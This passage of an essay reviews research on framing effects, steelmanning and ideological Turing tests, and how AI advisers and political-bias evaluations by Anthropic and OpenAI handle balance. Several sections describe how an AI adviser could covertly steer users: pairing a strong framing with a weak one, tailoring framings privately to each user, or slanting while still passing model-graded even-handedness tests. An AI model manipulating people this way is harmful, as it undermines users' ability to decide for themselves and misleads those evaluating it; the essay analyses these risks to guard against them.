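Peng and colleagues also found that framing affected students more when they were advising someone else than when they were choosing for themselves. The difference between the survival and mortality versions was 1.25 points for advice and 0.36 points for their own choices, and the smaller difference was not statistically significant. Peng and colleagues explain that people think about their own decisions in concrete detail and about other people's more abstractly, which lets the general impression created by a framing have more influence on advice.

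If this is right, the adviser, as well as the patient, needs to see both versions. A doctor might be swayed by a slanted description that the patient would resist, and then pass it on as a recommendation. Showing the patient both versions at that point would come too late.

However, the paper's statistics are inconsistent. The text reports no significant interaction between role and framing, while the abstract and conclusion report one. The reported *p*-value is .045, which would normally count as significant, but the *F* values printed next to the main results don't match their *p*-values. These *F* values appear to be mean squares, an intermediate step in the calculation. Dividing them by about 2.1, the variance implied by the published standard deviations, gives *F* values that fit. The columns for men and women also appear to have been swapped in the advice groups. These look like reporting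 errors, and they don't change the averages, but the finding that framing affects advice more than it affects personal choice is only just significant.

Earlier evidence is mixed too. Peng and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Marteau in which framing affected people deciding as doctors but not as patients when the chance of surviving surgery was 10%. When the chance was 40%, framing affected people deciding as patients but not as doctors. The advisers in Peng's own study were all first-year students, whom the researchers chose partly because they knew about as much medicine as patients do.

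### Is the both-frames answer the person's true preference?

When people give one answer to the survival version, another to the mortality version and a third to the two together, the third can seem to be what they really want. Druckman (2001) argues carefully for this reading in *Evaluating framing effects*. Druckman gave people the disease problem in a survival format, a mortality format or both, and argued that the combined format is a useful baseline because it shows "unadulterated preferences", meaning preferences that neither framing has influenced on its own.

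A baseline is useful because it splits the frame gap into two parts. Without one, a researcher knows that the survival and mortality versions produce different answers but not how much each version shifts them. In Peng's advice groups, the 1.25-point gap consists of 0.38 between the survival and combined versions and 0.87 between the combined and mortality versions. By Druckman's standard, most of the distortion came from describing only the deaths.

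An adviser can give both sides in more than one way. DeKay's complete gain version and complete loss version both mention everyone who lives and everyone who dies, yet people chose the gamble 25.0% of the time under one and 34.9% under the other. The combined format therefore doesn't seem to reveal a single true preference.

The answers people give after seeing both versions may have no simple relation to the answers people give after seeing only one. In the drug experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, the answers of people who saw both presentations did not consistently match those of either single-framing group. The researchers concluded that it was unclear which choice represented a person's true preference.

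They still recommended showing both because it informs people more fully, and this seems the better argument. It holds even if people have no hidden preference for the right wording to uncover. A patient who saw only the survival figures might later say, "I would have chosen differently if you had told me how many die." Showing both prevents that complaint. The choices people make after seeing both are therefore a sensible reference point for judging how much a one-sided version steers them, provided nobody treats those choices as the correct ones.

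### What a speaker's choice of frame reveals

The psychologists Sher and McKenzie argue that framing often carries information, though the discussion so far has treated it as noise that a rational person would ignore. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman set out the argument in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*. People tend to describe good performance in positive terms and bad performance in negative terms. A sports analyst, for example, will mention how often a strong baseball team wins and how often a weak one loses. Listeners know this from experience, so when a speaker "leaks" an opinion by choosing a positive description, they infer that the result is good compared with some unstated norm.

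In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, Kühberger (2023) similarly concludes that framing effects point to adaptive ways of thinking, not simply to irrationality.

A serious objection to using the combined format as a baseline is that it can leave out information that a single frame conveys. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation. If surgeons usually say this about operations that go well, the patient learns both the survival rate and that the surgeon considers it a good one. A patient who hears "90% survive and 10% die" learns the rate but gets less of a hint about what the surgeon thinks of it. The second patient's preference is therefore no purer than the first's, because it rests on different information, and on less of it if the hint was accurate.

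How much that matters depends on whether the hint can be trusted. It can't be trusted in an experiment, where researchers assign the wording at random, or when the speaker is selling something. A chatbot's hint may be no better, because the chatbot could mention the failure rate only because the user's question did. The user would then be mistaking their own worry for new information. Sahn and colleagues themselves note that frames can lead people to false conclusions about what is normal.

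The surgeon can still offer an opinion by giving both figures and then saying outright that 90% is better than usual for this kind of operation. Patients can question that claim or ask for the evidence, which is hard to do when the surgeon only implies the opinion through one-sided wording.

In experiments, Sahn and colleagues gave a representative sample of American adults figures about school achievement, drinking water, marine pollution or access to hospitals. Negative figures, such as the percentage of people with unsafe water, made people angrier, more worried and more inclined to think that the government should act than the equivalent positive figures did. But support for a policy did not depend on whether it was described as producing more good outcomes or fewer bad ones. So giving both figures probably helps more when an adviser is describing how bad a situation is than when describing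 what a remedy would achieve.

### Rewriting a piece of medical advice

The best-known medical framing problem, from McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, is a good one to rewrite because it goes wrong in more than one way. The researchers asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery more attractive when they read about the chance of living. Here is how an adviser might present the choice using the mortality figures (which were written for an experiment and are no guide to treatment today):

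> I'd suggest radiation. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 10 die during treatment, 32 die within one year and 66 within five years. Of 100 who have radiation, none die during treatment, 23 die within one year and 78 within five years.

The advice is misleading even though every number in it is accurate. It never mentions survivors, and it opens by contrasting 10 deaths with none. McNeil and colleagues thought this contrast feels larger than the one between 90 survivors and 100.

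The mortality version can lead people to make a mistake in arithmetic. Its figures are running totals, so the 32 deaths after a year include the 10 during treatment. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, gave the original problem to 150 students in Milan and found that 81.3% chose surgery in the survival version but only 20.0% in the mortality version. Some students explained that they had added 10, 32 and 66, which gave 108 deaths among 100 patients. The same sum for radiation is 101, so surgery looked deadlier in the long run, though it is actually less deadly. Students of medicine and statistics also showed the framing effect.

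Macchi and Zulato then gave 180 other students either the original wording or a version that counted only the new deaths at each stage: 10 during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. With the original wording, 64.4% chose surgery in the survival version and 22.2% in the mortality version. With the new wording, the framing effect disappeared. Simply showing the two versions together is therefore risky, because a reader who misunderstands the death figures will be confused by survival figures that seem to contradict them.

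A better version gives survivors and deaths at each stage and counts each death once:

> Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 are alive when treatment ends and 10 have died. Another 22 die in the first year, leaving 68 alive, and another 34 die over the next four years, leaving 34 alive. Of 100 people who have radiation, all 100 are alive when treatment ends. In the first year 23 die, leaving 77 alive, and another 55 die over the next four years, leaving 22 alive. Radiation is safer at first and is still ahead by 9 people in 100 after one year, but surgery is ahead by 12 in 100 after five years. I lean towards radiation because you told me that the coming year matters most to you. If living for at least five years matters more, these figures favour surgery.

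The first two paragraphs complete the description of both options, using "alive" and "died" instead of negations. The third restates the comparison at the two points where it comes out differently, so the reader doesn't have to subtract. It keeps the recommendation but ties it to a reason the patient can reject. Separate experiments support the parts of this rewrite, but an adviser who planned to use it widely would need to test it as a whole, including whether it matters that surgery comes first. If the surgeon knows that 10 deaths in 100 is high for this operation, the advice should include that, because the balanced wording no longer implies it.

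## Showing framings that stress different considerations

Someone who hears that 90 out of 100 people survive can work out that 10 die. A moral or political framing doesn't reveal what it omits in this way. A mayor who hears that a Ku Klux Klan rally is a matter of free speech can't work out from this which other considerations were left out. They might include public safety, the cost of policing, the fear of Black residents, or the precedent for the next group that wants a permit. An adviser who wants to offset the free-speech framing must pick a few others from an open-ended set, and that choice is itself a kind of emphasis framing.

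The goal changes too. A frame gap of zero is ideal for the disease problem, but a mayor who hears about safety for the first time has a reason to change her mind, so a gap of zero here could mean that people ignored the new consideration.

The frame gap can also miss a real effect, because framing sometimes changes people's reasons but not their choices. Druckman describes work by Kinder and Sanders in which white Americans opposed affirmative action under two different framings. When the policy was framed as an undeserved advantage, their opposition rested largely on racial considerations such as prejudice. When it was framed as reverse discrimination, their opposition rested on how much they thought the policy threatened them and their group. Evidence that the policy did very little harm to white applicants might sway people who had read the reverse discrimination framing but not those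 who had read the undeserved advantage framing.

### When two framings compete

Most framing experiments give each person one framing, but in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) randomly varied whether people heard one framing, its opposite, or both. One of their experiments asked about spending on the poor, framed in terms of getting ahead or higher taxes. The other asked about an extremist rally, framed in terms of free speech or public safety. A single framing could pull people away from the side that matched their existing values. When people heard both, the framings largely offset each other, and people tended to choose the side that matched those values.

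This is encouraging for anyone who wants to add a counterframe, but the framings in each pair were about equally strong. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested framings of unequal strength. A separate group first rated how persuasive various framings were. Adults and college students then read different combinations of strong and weak framings, on either a plan to manage urban growth or an extremist rally. For urban growth, the strong framings were the protection of open space (in favour) and the economic cost (against). The weak ones were building stronger communities (in favour) and voters' lack of competence to decide such matters (against). Some people read one framing, some read one from each side, and some read more from one side than the other.

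A framing's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated. Two strong framings on opposite sides largely cancelled out, but when a weak one met a strong one, the strong one prevailed, and repeating the weak one did little to help. Chong and Druckman also raise the possibility that a weak framing backfires because it suggests that its side has no better argument.

An adviser can show both sides every time and still steer people by pairing a strong framing for the recommended option with a weak one against it. Because everyone sees the same pair, there is no frame gap to measure, and the influence appears only in the net shift. Testing the framings on a separate group first, as Chong and Druckman did, would reveal the difference in strength.

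A sensible rule for the adviser is to give each side its best available framing and accept whatever difference in strength remains. Some positions have less to be said for them, and a writer who exaggerates the case for the weaker side until it scores as well as the stronger one misinforms the reader. Ratings of persuasiveness don't settle how strong a case is, since a framing can persuade by frightening people.

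*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis of 138 experiments, found that framing had medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions, but small ones in studies where framings competed, and negligible ones on behaviour. The small average effect under competition is consistent with opposed framings often cancelling out. But an average can hide pairs in which one framing is much stronger than the other, and those pairs matter most when a single adviser writes both sides.

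### Why competing interpretations can cancel out the evidence

Emphasis framing also works on facts that everyone already has. A salesperson and a sceptic can stress different parts of the same track record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) model this kind of persuasion mathematically in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their model, the persuader cannot change or hide the data and can only offer an interpretation of it. The listener adopts the interpretation with the highest "fit", which is the probability of the data under that interpretation, given what the listener believed beforehand.

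In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance *θ* that the sixth will succeed, and starts out thinking that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The true interpretation is that *θ* was the same for all five companies, which gives a prediction of 57%. The entrepreneur says that this time is different: something changed after the second failure, so only the three successes count. That raises the prediction to 80%, and it also fits better:

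$$\text{fit}_{\text{true}} = \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\theta^3\,d\theta = \tfrac{1}{60} \approx 1.7\%$$

$$\text{fit}_{\text{different}} = \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,d\theta \times \int_0^1 \theta^3\,d\theta = \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 8.3\%$$

An investor who hears both therefore picks the false one. Hearing the true account gives no protection here, because the entrepreneur designed the pitch after seeing the data, while the true account can explain the data only as a run of luck.

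There is a limit to what a persuader can achieve. An interpretation that fits well makes the data unsurprising, and unsurprising data shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that the best possible fit is one divided by the largest factor by which the interpretation raises any belief:

$$\text{best fit} = \frac{1}{\max\left(\text{belief after} / \text{belief before}\right)}$$

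If an investor thinks 20% of funds are good, a broker who wants to raise that estimate to 50% has to multiply it by 2.5. The broker's story can therefore have a fit of at most 1/2.5, or 40%. If the investor already has an explanation that fits better than 40%, the broker won't persuade them.

The same formula shows that the plain truth can be a weak constraint. In the entrepreneur's case, the truth has a fit of only 1/60, so a rival story can multiply some beliefs by 60. If the investor is willing to consider any story, the entrepreneur can move all of the investor's belief to the top sixtieth of the range, from about 98.3% to 100%, for an average prediction of 99%. The table compares this with other kinds of competition.

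| Who offers an interpretation | Stories the investor will consider | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the investor already has the true one) | – | 57% |
| Entrepreneur, against the plain truth | "This time is different" only | 80% |
| Entrepreneur, against the plain truth | Any | 99% |
| Entrepreneur, against someone who bends the story to get the right answer | Any | 76% |
| Entrepreneur, against someone who wants a low prediction | Any | 50% |

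The last row is the closest to showing two opposed framings. Each side has to find a story that the other can't beat on fit. The story that this track record was bound to happen whatever the entrepreneur's ability has a fit of 100%, so neither side can beat it. It also gives the investor no reason to change their estimate, which stays at the 50% they started with. Competition has removed the entrepreneur's influence, but the investor also learns nothing from the track record. The loss is small here, since the evidence supports an estimate of 57%, but with ten successes out of ten the evidence would support 92% and the investor would still be at 50%.

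This casts some doubt on Sniderman and Theriault's encouraging finding. People who return to their prior values after hearing both sides may have resisted manipulation, but they would make the same choices if they had let two arguments cancel out when one should have changed their minds.

The row with 76% raises the question of whether a well-meaning adviser should lie. A false story leads the investor to the correct 57% and fits the data 29 times better than the truth, so telling it could protect the investor better. But this would be a bad policy for anyone who gives advice more than once, because the investor would be right about the sixth company for the wrong reason and would then misread the seventh.

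### Do people behave as the model assumes?

The results depend on strong assumptions. Listeners in the model judge the interpretations they hear but never think of their own, and they adopt one completely instead of weighing several. They don't distrust an interested party or allow for the persuader having chosen an interpretation after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results are broadly similar when listeners are more sceptical or average over interpretations. The complete return to 50% also requires a listener who will consider any interpretation. When the range of interpretations is limited, competition pulls beliefs towards the starting point but not all the way.

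In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) tested the central assumption that people follow only the interpretation that best fits what they see. Participants saw a signal and two interpretations of it. The researchers had randomly picked one interpretation as the true one, and they told participants what each implied so that they didn't have to calculate it. A third of the answers followed only the interpretation that fitted best, and 12% followed only the one that fitted worst. Another 18% combined the two but ignored what the signal revealed about which was right, and 8% combined them correctly. Following the best fit was still the most common approach when the researchers added a third interpretation that gave the correct answer outright. The assumption therefore describes a large minority of participants fairly well, and most of the others made different mistakes.

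In *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024), people played advisers and investors. Both saw whether a company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years, and knew that it had changed its chief executive at some point. The adviser told the investor when the change had happened and how likely success was before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor became too optimistic or too pessimistic, and they changed the whole story to encourage this, for example by moving the date of the change so that the new chief executive got credit for more good years. When investors saw an adviser's story next to the true one and had to say which was closer to the truth, they chose the adviser's 49% of the time. Luck can affect ten results so much that a false story easily fits them as well as the truth, so the investors' choices weren't simply due to gullibility.

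Competition did help in one way, since advisers made less biased claims when they knew they faced a better-fitting story. Barron and Fries also tried three other interventions to protect investors, but none brought the average investor closer to the truth.

### Several framings from one adviser

The restraint in these experiments came from a rival, and an adviser who writes all the framings has none. Aina's *Tailored Stories* extends the model to a single persuader who supplies several interpretations before knowing what the listener will observe. Suppose a politician tells voters before an election that the count may be fair or it may be rigged. His supporters will find the fair count more plausible if he wins and the rigged one more plausible if he loses, so either result makes them surer that he is the rightful winner. In half of the cases where Aina and Schneider could compare a participant's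 answers to opposite signals, both answers had moved in the same direction, as the supporters' beliefs do here.

If a chatbot offers four framings that all lead to the same recommendation, and each user picks the one that suits them, the variety adds to the chatbot's influence. A quick check is to ask which option each framing supports and what a person would have to believe to reject the recommendation.

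An adviser's framing is a bigger problem when the advice is private. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give an example in which a broker can persuade two investors with different starting beliefs to buy the same fund by explaining its past returns differently to each, although no single explanation works on both. An AI adviser talks to people one at a time and could easily tailor its framings in this way. Giving everyone who asks the same question the same core set of framings would prevent this tailoring and let outsiders inspect the set.

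### Three framings of what we owe the future

Moral framings have no "fit" in the model's sense, because no data could show that free speech is the correct way to see a rally. Levine, in *choosing models that illuminate issues*, warns against treating rival value-laden descriptions as mere matters of taste, and also against expecting research to settle which is right. People can deliberate about these descriptions, but they need more than data to do it.

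Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. New clinics would save 1,000 lives in the next few years. Sealing a buried waste site would prevent a leak that will otherwise kill 5,000 people in 200 years' time. An official asks an adviser how much weight to give future generations, and the adviser offers three framings:

- Equal worth: a person's date of birth matters no more than their place of birth, so 5,000 deaths are worse than 1,000.
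- Present claims: the people who need the clinics are alive now, pay for the government and depend on it, and it owes them more than it owes strangers who don't yet exist.
- Uncertain forecasts: nobody knows what the world will be like in 200 years, and someone may well have cleaned up the site by then.

Each framing could reasonably move the official. Equal worth favours sealing the site, and present claims favour the clinics. Uncertainty could favour either, depending on the yearly chance that someone else deals with the site, although it sounds as though it favours the clinics. If that chance is 1%, sealing the site saves about 670 lives on average (5,000 × 0.99²⁰⁰), which is fewer than the clinics save. If it is 0.5%, sealing saves about 1,800, which is more. An adviser who mentions the uncertainty without this arithmetic leaves the official to rely on an impression when they could have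 used a calculation.

The three framings are less varied than they look, because they all treat both groups as people the government might rescue and differ only over how much each rescue counts. They leave out who buried the waste. If the present generation buried it and enjoyed the benefits, sealing the site is less like charity and more like not poisoning people. Someone could accept that argument while thinking that future lives count for less. The framings also leave out whether today's voters have any right to impose this risk on people who can't vote, and the view that a community holds its land in trust for its descendants, which isn't about counting lives.

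How the adviser divides the considerations also matters. "Someone may clean up the site" and "doctors may be able to treat the illness" could be one framing or two. Splitting them makes the case for the clinics look longer without adding a new kind of reason.

### Widening the set

The most direct way to widen the set is to get framings from people who hold the rival views. For the waste site, these might include a family living near it, a doctor who would work in one of the clinics, an economist who discounts future benefits, and someone from a religious tradition that stresses stewardship. The adviser should ask them to describe the decision in their own words before showing them its own list, because people who see a list first tend to comment on what is there. If the adviser then shortens a description, the person who wrote it should check that the short version still contains what matters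 to them. However, nobody can recruit a person from 2226, and everyone who claims to speak for future people is alive now and has views of their own.

The official is another source of framings. The listeners in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model are easy to mislead partly because they can't come up with interpretations themselves. An adviser can help its users come up with their own by asking "What matters most to you here?" before it offers any framing.

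Writing down the question behind each framing also makes it easier to notice which questions nobody has asked. Equal worth, present claims and uncertain forecasts all concern how much these lives should count, which leaves out who caused the danger and who gets to decide.

Reversing the roles can bring in a consideration that no one has mentioned. Druckman recalls an old survey question about whether the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters and allow them to report the news as they saw it. Only 36% of Americans agreed. When the interviewers first asked whether a Communist country should let in American reporters on the same terms, 73% agreed. The extra question contained no argument, but it made people think about even-handedness. The official could ask whether people in the 1820s should have sealed a site that would otherwise be leaking today. Since a question that can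 move opinion by 37 points is itself a strong framing, the adviser should present it as one of the set, not as a neutral introduction.

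## Writing the strongest case for the opposing view

An adviser who recommends sealing the waste site can add a paragraph in favour of the clinics but write it so badly that the clinics still look like the weaker choice. A steelman is meant to prevent this, but the adviser may not know how supporters of the clinics think, so someone needs to check the result.

### From Mill to the forums

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest. He thought hearing them from one's own teachers was not enough, because teachers state the arguments in their own way and add refutations. By that standard, an adviser's steelman is always a substitute for talking to a real opponent.

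The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers rules for critics, which he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The first, which *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) quotes, is to restate the other person's position so well that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". Next, the critic lists points of agreement and anything learned from the other person, and only then may criticise.

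The word "steelman" is popular on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. LessWrong's *Steelmanning* calls steelmanning the opposite of strawmanning, which means distorting a view so that it is easy to refute. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, adds that the stronger version of a view need not be the one the other person presented.

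Critics worry about that addition because a writer who decides which version is strongest can replace what opponents think with whatever the writer finds plausible. Bensinger calls steelmanning a useful niche skill but doesn't want it to be standard in most arguments. Argumentation theorists have noticed the same problem, and *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) uses the name "iron man fallacy" for wrongly rebuilding an opponent's argument as a stronger one.

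Others on the forum defend steelmanning, as in the reply *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. A commenter on Bensinger's post gives the example of a philosopher criticising another's paper. The critic mainly wants to find out which of the paper's conclusions are correct, and cares less about what its author really thinks. If the paper's argument is bad but a similar one is good, the critic needs to notice the good one.

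This disagreement seems to be about two different jobs an adviser can do. To make the right choice, an official needs the best argument for the clinics, whoever thought of it, but to understand the clinics' supporters, the official needs the arguments they actually hold. An adviser can supply both, as long as it labels which is which.

### Four steps and a worked example

An adviser can put these ideas into practice as follows:

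1. State the view in words its holders accept. "Future people matter less" is a poor start, because many supporters of the clinics don't believe it.
2. Give the reasons and evidence that persuade its holders, including any that leave the adviser cold.
3. Name the point on which the disagreement turns, and say what would settle it.
4. Show the draft to people who hold the view, ask what is wrong or missing, and revise it.

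After the first three steps, the case for the clinics might read:

> The people who need these clinics will die in the next few years unless we act now. The waste site won't leak for 200 years, so later governments will have many chances to seal it. We think the 5,000 people at risk there count just as much, but that someone else can still rescue them. We would change our minds if there were good reason to believe that the chance of such a rescue is below about 0.8% a year.

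The last sentence turns a vague dispute about the future into a question that people can investigate. The figure is the yearly chance *q* of someone else dealing with the site at which both projects save the same number of lives on average:

$$5000 \times (1-q)^{200} = 1000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.2^{1/200} \approx 0.8\%$$

The draft might still need revision after the fourth step. Some supporters may say that the argument about waiting is fine but isn't theirs, because they think a government owes more to the people who pay for it and depend on it. The draft left out that reason and replaced it with one that suits an adviser who likes to count lives, which is what critics of steelmanning warn about. The adviser should put the supporters' own reason back and keep the argument about waiting, marked as an addition.

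### The ideological Turing test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a more formal version of the fourth step in *The Ideological Turing Test* (2011). A person has to convince opponents that he or she is on their side, just as a machine in Alan Turing's original test has to convince people that it is human. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. The economist Paul Krugman would face the same test among libertarians.

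Psychologists had already tried something similar. Econlib, the economics site that published Caplan's proposal, describes a 1972 experiment by Dawes and colleagues in which hawks and doves wrote statements and then rejected those that seemed too extreme. Hawks rejected 16 of 40 statements by doves and 11 of 40 by other hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 by hawks and 8 of 40 by other doves. Doves seem to have exaggerated how extreme hawks were, while hawks seem to have had only a weak tendency to do the same.

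Brand and colleagues ran a much larger test in Britain. They asked 600 people to give three reasons for their own position on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit, and three reasons that someone on the other side might give. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with each reason, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written it. A reason written for the other side passed if a rater on that side scored it at least as high as the average for that side's own reasons, rounded to the nearest whole number.

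| Position | Average rating, reasons by holders | Average rating, reasons by opponents | Opponents' reasons that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |

All the ratings come from people who held the position. They rated the imitations slightly lower than the genuine ones in every row, with the largest differences on vaccines. The pass rates are harder to interpret because non-vegans were lukewarm about their own side's reasons, so a vegan's imitation could pass with a rating of 4 ("neither agree nor disagree"). When Brand and colleagues required at least "agree", only 32% of the vegans' imitations passed.

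The researchers also rewrote every reason in the first person and removed insults. One person's remark about "idiots" who think a vaccine will make them magnetic became a plain statement of that belief. These edits were needed to hide who had written what, but as a result, the study shows how well people know their opponents' reasons, not how fairly they would express them.

In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, the imitators did even better. The researchers told 902 American partisans to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and half had to pose as a member of the party they opposed. Another 746 partisans then tried to pick out the fakes, for a bonus of up to $4, and did no better than chance. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates.

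An adviser's confidence or expertise is a poor substitute for asking people who hold the view to check a steelman. Writers in the American experiment could not predict how convincing their own statements would be. In the British one, people who said they often researched the topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass. An AI checker may be a poor substitute too. When the American team gave GPT-4 the readers' task in May 2024, it judged statements genuine even more often than people did. Newer models might do better, but a developer would have to test them against people who hold the view before relying on them.

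In a less encouraging experiment, Yeomans (2022, *The straw man effect*) paid people to describe the most common arguments for and against Obamacare, and according to Experimental History they were not good at imitating the other side. The topic may explain the difference, and so may the method, because Yeomans compared the arguments using language-processing software, which can detect differences that people miss. In the American party experiment, a statistical model identified about 70% of the statements correctly, although human readers did no better than chance.

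Writing a short statement is also easier than passing Caplan's hour of questions. One reader of the American study pointed out that anybody can write "I am a Republican", and wondered why a paragraph should be very different. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* proposes a tougher version, in which experts question the imitator at length, and the imitator may not leave out relevant information or make the other side look irrational. The post argues that nobody could pass without accepting that the other side is rational from some perspective.

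Even a tougher test wouldn't show that a steelman is strong. Brand and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with a reason, and deliberately didn't ask whether it was a good one. A familiar slogan could pass easily, and an excellent argument that few supporters have heard could fail. So the people who check a draft need to say whether it describes what they think and whether they could make a better case themselves. The adviser then has the separate problem of choosing which of several good arguments to lead with.

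### What AI developers ask of their models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted the ideological Turing test as a goal. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company says that Claude should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, in a way that each side would recognise and support. Claude should also prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where there is no consensus on the facts or the morality. The company explains in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its statement of how its models should think and behave, also contains a principle of treating political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour.

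The words "when asked" limit how much this protects a user, because someone who doesn't suspect that advice is one-sided has no reason to ask for the other side. Anthropic has even discouraged Claude from volunteering it, by rewarding responses in training that fit the statement "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". It is reasonable to try to keep the model from lecturing people, but a model that follows this statement closely may leave the slant in a user's question unchallenged. Companies that build their own products on Claude also don't have to follow the standards on even-handedness.

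OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the February 2025 version, which included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both were defaults that users could override. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

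*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the spec that goes further than Anthropic's "when asked". Under it, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and raise these when appropriate. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can mention that they might regret it. But the model must not treat its guess about what the user would decide on reflection as a decision the user has made. An adviser could likewise offer the strongest case against its advice without being asked, and leave the choice to the user.

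OpenAI also tests for political bias, and *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts a response as biased if it stresses one legitimate perspective or omits others when the user hasn't asked for a single side. This definition covers emphasis framing and omission, even when every fact in the response is correct.

### The paired-prompt test

Anthropic's own test, published in November 2025, gives a model two requests on the same political topic from opposite sides. A pair might ask about healthcare policy, once from a Democratic perspective and once from a Republican one. There are 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main analysis, grades the responses on three measures:

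- Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which both responses are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail.
- Opposing perspectives is the share of responses that acknowledge the other side, through caveats, expressions of uncertainty or a direct account of its views.
- Refusals is the share of requests that the model declines.

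Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The test conditions weren't quite the same, because Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), while Gemini and GPT-5 had none. Newer models have replaced all of these, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for the test to show improvement.

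A high score also doesn't rule out a small, steady slant. In Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval*, the grader gives each pair a probability of being even-handed, and the pair passes if that probability is above 50%. A model whose essays for one party were always slightly better could therefore pass nearly every time.

The opposing-perspectives score is a poor measure of steelmanning, because a response can earn credit with an "although" or a "however". Opus 4.1 scored highest at 46%, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 35%, Grok 4 at 34% and Llama 4 at 31%. Llama was by far the least even-handed model, yet it acknowledged the other side more often than Gemini, the most even-handed. A model can hedge often and still write much better essays for one side. An excellent one-sided essay that a user requested would also score nothing, because it lacks caveats.

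It also matters that a model does the grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs they both graded, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. But graders that agree can still share a blind spot, and these two sometimes applied different standards. Anthropic reports in an appendix that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response politely avoided the request, or in which one side got a clearly more persuasive answer. Claude marked those pairs as failures. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, so its 66% score depends partly on the choice of grader.

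The larger problem is that the test compares essays that two different users requested. Someone who asks whether a town should allow a rally gets one answer, and that answer may be slanted even if the model can write equally good essays for both sides when asked. The test also stops after one message and mostly covers American politics. Its scores don't measure how the responses affect readers' opinions, which takes a different kind of experiment.

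Nor does anyone from either side check the essays, although Anthropic's stated goal is that each side would recognise its own views. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard that would require this. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the shares of each side who say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, the best answer is the one with the highest approval among those that both sides approve of equally:

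$$\text{maximise } a \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_1 = a_2 = a$$

Stray rejects the simpler goal of an AI that has no effect on what people believe, because such a system would have to lie to stop people from changing their minds. That is also a good reason not to aim for a net shift of zero when advice contains something the user didn't know.

Equal approval can conflict with accuracy, though. Suppose 80% of one side but only 40% of the other approve of a correct answer, because it includes a fact the second side dislikes. An adviser could equalize approval by leaving the fact out. To prevent that, the adviser would have to first decide which facts belong in the answer, then use approval only to judge how the answer presents each side's arguments.

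## Choosing which counterargument counts as strongest

An adviser that promises to show the strongest counterargument has to decide what "strongest" means. It could mean the argument with the best logic, the one most likely to persuade this reader, the one that matters most to people who hold the opposing view, or the one that would change the decision if it were true. These may be four different arguments, so an adviser that can choose the meaning can keep its promise and still protect its recommendation by picking whichever argument damages it least.

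### Four arguments and four winners

Take the adviser who recommends sealing the waste site instead of building clinics. Suppose it puts the yearly chance that someone else will deal with the site at 0.5%, so that sealing saves about 1,800 lives on average and the clinics save 1,000. The official who has to decide used to be a rural doctor. Supporters of the clinics make four arguments:

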